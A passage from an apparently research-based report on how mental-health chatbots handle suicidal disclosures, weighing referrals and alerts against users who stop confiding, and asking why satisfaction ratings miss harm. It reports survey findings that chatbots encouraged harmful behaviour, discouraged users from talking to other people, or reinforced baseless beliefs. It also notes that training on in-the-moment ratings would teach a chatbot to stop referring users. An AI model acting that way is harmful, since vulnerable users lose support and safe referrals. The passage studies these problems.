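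A therapist interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that when she had to report clients' suicidal intent, they sometimes told her they would never share anything with her again, because they didn't want her to call the police. She could usually try to rebuild their trust over later sessions, but she doubted that an AI could. This fits the earlier evidence that survivors of partner violence held back from people they thought would report them.

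Some users also suspect they have been reported when they haven't. The man whose chatbot told him to see a doctor said he no longer felt it was on his side and wondered what would happen to the information he had given it. Koko gave its users only a list of services, yet fear of the police was their second most common reason for not using it. A crisis notice could therefore say who, if anyone, will learn about the conversation. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' study rated openness about the limits of privacy as the second most important of seven qualities in a supportive chatbot, above emotional warmth.

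None of these studies measured whether people write less to a chatbot once they know about alerts. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning volunteers to chatbots that differ only in who may see a message about suicide: nobody, a company reviewer, a parent or the police. Each volunteer would also fill in an anonymous questionnaire, so that researchers could see who had suicidal thoughts but didn't tell the chatbot. The warnings about who may see messages would have to be true, which makes the police version difficult to run. If 10% of volunteers would normally disclose suicidal thoughts, detecting a fall to 8% would take about 3,200 people in each group.

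The number of lost disclosures that would outweigh the benefit of alerts depends on how many more users the alerts lead to get help. In a hypothetical example, 600 of 1,000 at-risk users tell the chatbot, and a referral leads 60 of them (10%) to get help. Also alerting a parent raises the share of disclosing users who get help to 15%, but some users stop disclosing.

| Users who still tell the chatbot | Users who get help |
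|---|---|
| 600 | 90 |
| 500 | 75 |
| 400 | 60 |
| 300 | 45 |

The alerts help more people than the referral alone unless more than a third of those users stop disclosing. Users who say nothing get neither an alert nor a referral. The real threshold would be lower, because some alerts do harm and the users who stop disclosing may be the ones with the most to fear.

It also matters whether people who stop confiding in a chatbot would turn to a person instead. Heo and colleagues studied this in an August 2026 preprint, *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*. According to Nepal and colleagues, the study found that people's intentions to seek help from chatbots were largely disconnected from their intentions to seek it from other people. Someone who would tell a chatbot is therefore about as likely as anyone else to tell a friend or a doctor. This gives little support to the fear that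 chatbots draw people away from human help, but also little reason to expect that someone who stops talking to a chatbot will call a friend. However, the finding is about intentions, which people often don't act on.

Some users may have no support other than AI. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 16.3% of participants (33 people) said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of them had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. These users could benefit most from a referral that works, but they could also be harmed most if an alert makes them stop talking.

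### Satisfied users and missing users

Operators can easily ask users whether a conversation helped, but the answers are a poor guide to safety. In the Dutch trial, people who read the message about their reason for not calling were more satisfied and said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, but they were no more likely to click on the link. On Koko, the extra questions seemed to increase the use of crisis services, but both groups rated the bot about equally well.

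Satisfaction ratings can also hide harm. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, about three-quarters of participants often found their conversations with AI helpful, and only 3.0% often found them harmful. Yet 54.0% said that a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced a baseless belief. The figure was 66.7% among people with active suicidal thoughts, and 19 out of 21 among those who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. People with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits, so an average rating would not show that one group faced more danger. The difference may be partly because people at higher risk raise more dangerous subjects, which gives a chatbot more chances to respond badly.

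Ratings also depend on when users give them. The man who lost his temper with ChatGPT would have given it a terrible rating that evening and a good one later. A company that trained its chatbot on the first rating would teach it not to refer him.

Surveys and interviews also leave out the people whose experiences would be most informative. Tang and colleagues' participants volunteered to talk about chatbots, and Varadarajan and colleagues recruited only people who had used AI for support in the past year. That survey therefore missed people who stopped using chatbots more than a year ago, whether because a refusal hurt them or because they called the hotline, got good care and no longer needed a chatbot. People who died by suicide are missing from all of this research, whether or not a chatbot referred them. On Koko, users at high risk were slightly less likely to answer the follow-up, and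 the researchers had no way to find out what had happened to those who didn't answer.

Operators could fill a small part of this gap by counting the users who never return after a crisis notice, but an inactive account wouldn't show whether its owner found help, moved to another app or died.
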